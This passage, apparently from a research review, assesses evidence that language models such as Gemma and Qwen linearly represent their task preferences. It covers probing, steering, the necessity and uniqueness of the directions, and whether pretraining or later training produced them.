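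In a related experiment, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering improved substantially. The ordinary probes were partly made up of directions that predict the concept but have little effect on the output. The preference vector in Qwen could have the same problem, since the regression used to find it also corrects for covariance. A difference in means between tasks Qwen prefers and tasks it avoids might steer the model better.

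Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that Gemma 2-2B's activations perfectly separate real places and people from made-up ones. But adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations to the model's activations made it invent more answers. Two directions that both detected made-up names almost perfectly were about 83 degrees apart, and neither was close to the direction that made the model decline to answer. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps computer-readable output in formatting marks, one direction both detected and controlled it. The angle between separately built detection and control directions didn't predict which behaviours were steerable, so researchers have to test steering directly.

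Steering directions aren't unique either. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven kinds of prompt to build steering vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well.

Steering with Gemma's preference vector can control its choices, but Gemma doesn't need the vector to make them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found the reverse. Removing the readable information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model relied on it to some extent, but steering along a fixed direction didn't correct the errors.

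### Scoring the evidence

The table gives the results of the five tests for the preference vector in both models and for the valence–assent axis in Qwen2.5-14B. A dash means that none of the experiments above is relevant to the test.

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B | Valence–assent axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Strong | Strong | Strong, just before the answer |
| Generalisation | Strong for topics, partial for personas | Strong for topics, near zero for a trained-in persona | Strong across kinds of judgment |
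| Control | Strong | Almost none in a small pilot | Strong |
| Necessity | Failed | – | – |
| Uniqueness | Failed | – | Unclear |

Gemma's choices therefore don't lie on a single internal dimension, even though one score per task describes them well. Researchers can use one direction in Gemma to read and change its choices, but other directions carry much of the same information. Gilg and colleagues claim only that such a direction exists. The evidence is weaker for Qwen-3.5-122B, where they have shown only an accurate predictor.

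The prediction results are the most secure but the least informative about mechanism. The control results are the most impressive, but for revealed preferences they rest on one model. Necessity deserves more work, since removing a few dozen directions at once would show whether the network's preferences occupy a small subspace or are spread across most of the activation space.

### Where the direction came from

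These results do not show that human comparisons created the direction. The scores come from choices by finished models, after pretraining, instruction tuning and usually some form of preference training. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* found that activations from the pretrained version of Gemma predicted the finished model's scores on new topics at 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the finished model's own activations, so much of the information was present before the model was trained to be an assistant.

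The gap between 0.63 and 0.82 was widest for harmful requests, security, mathematics and coding, which developers focus on after pretraining. That suggests later training contributed something, but without the intermediate checkpoints, we can't tell whether the contribution came from comparisons or from example answers. The pretrained figure also doesn't show that the pretrained network had preferences, because it may have represented descriptive facts that later training turned into reasons for choosing.

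Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on votes between pairs of outcomes and then measured the model's own choices. The votes came from a larger model playing American citizens with varied backgrounds, and the smaller model was trained to reproduce the share of votes for each option. Its agreement with the majority on new pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so pairwise data can change what a model chooses. But the training also penalised changes to the model's activations on ordinary text, so the new choices may have come largely from using existing representations differently. Probing and steering the model before and after training, and repeating the training with reversed votes, would help to settle this.
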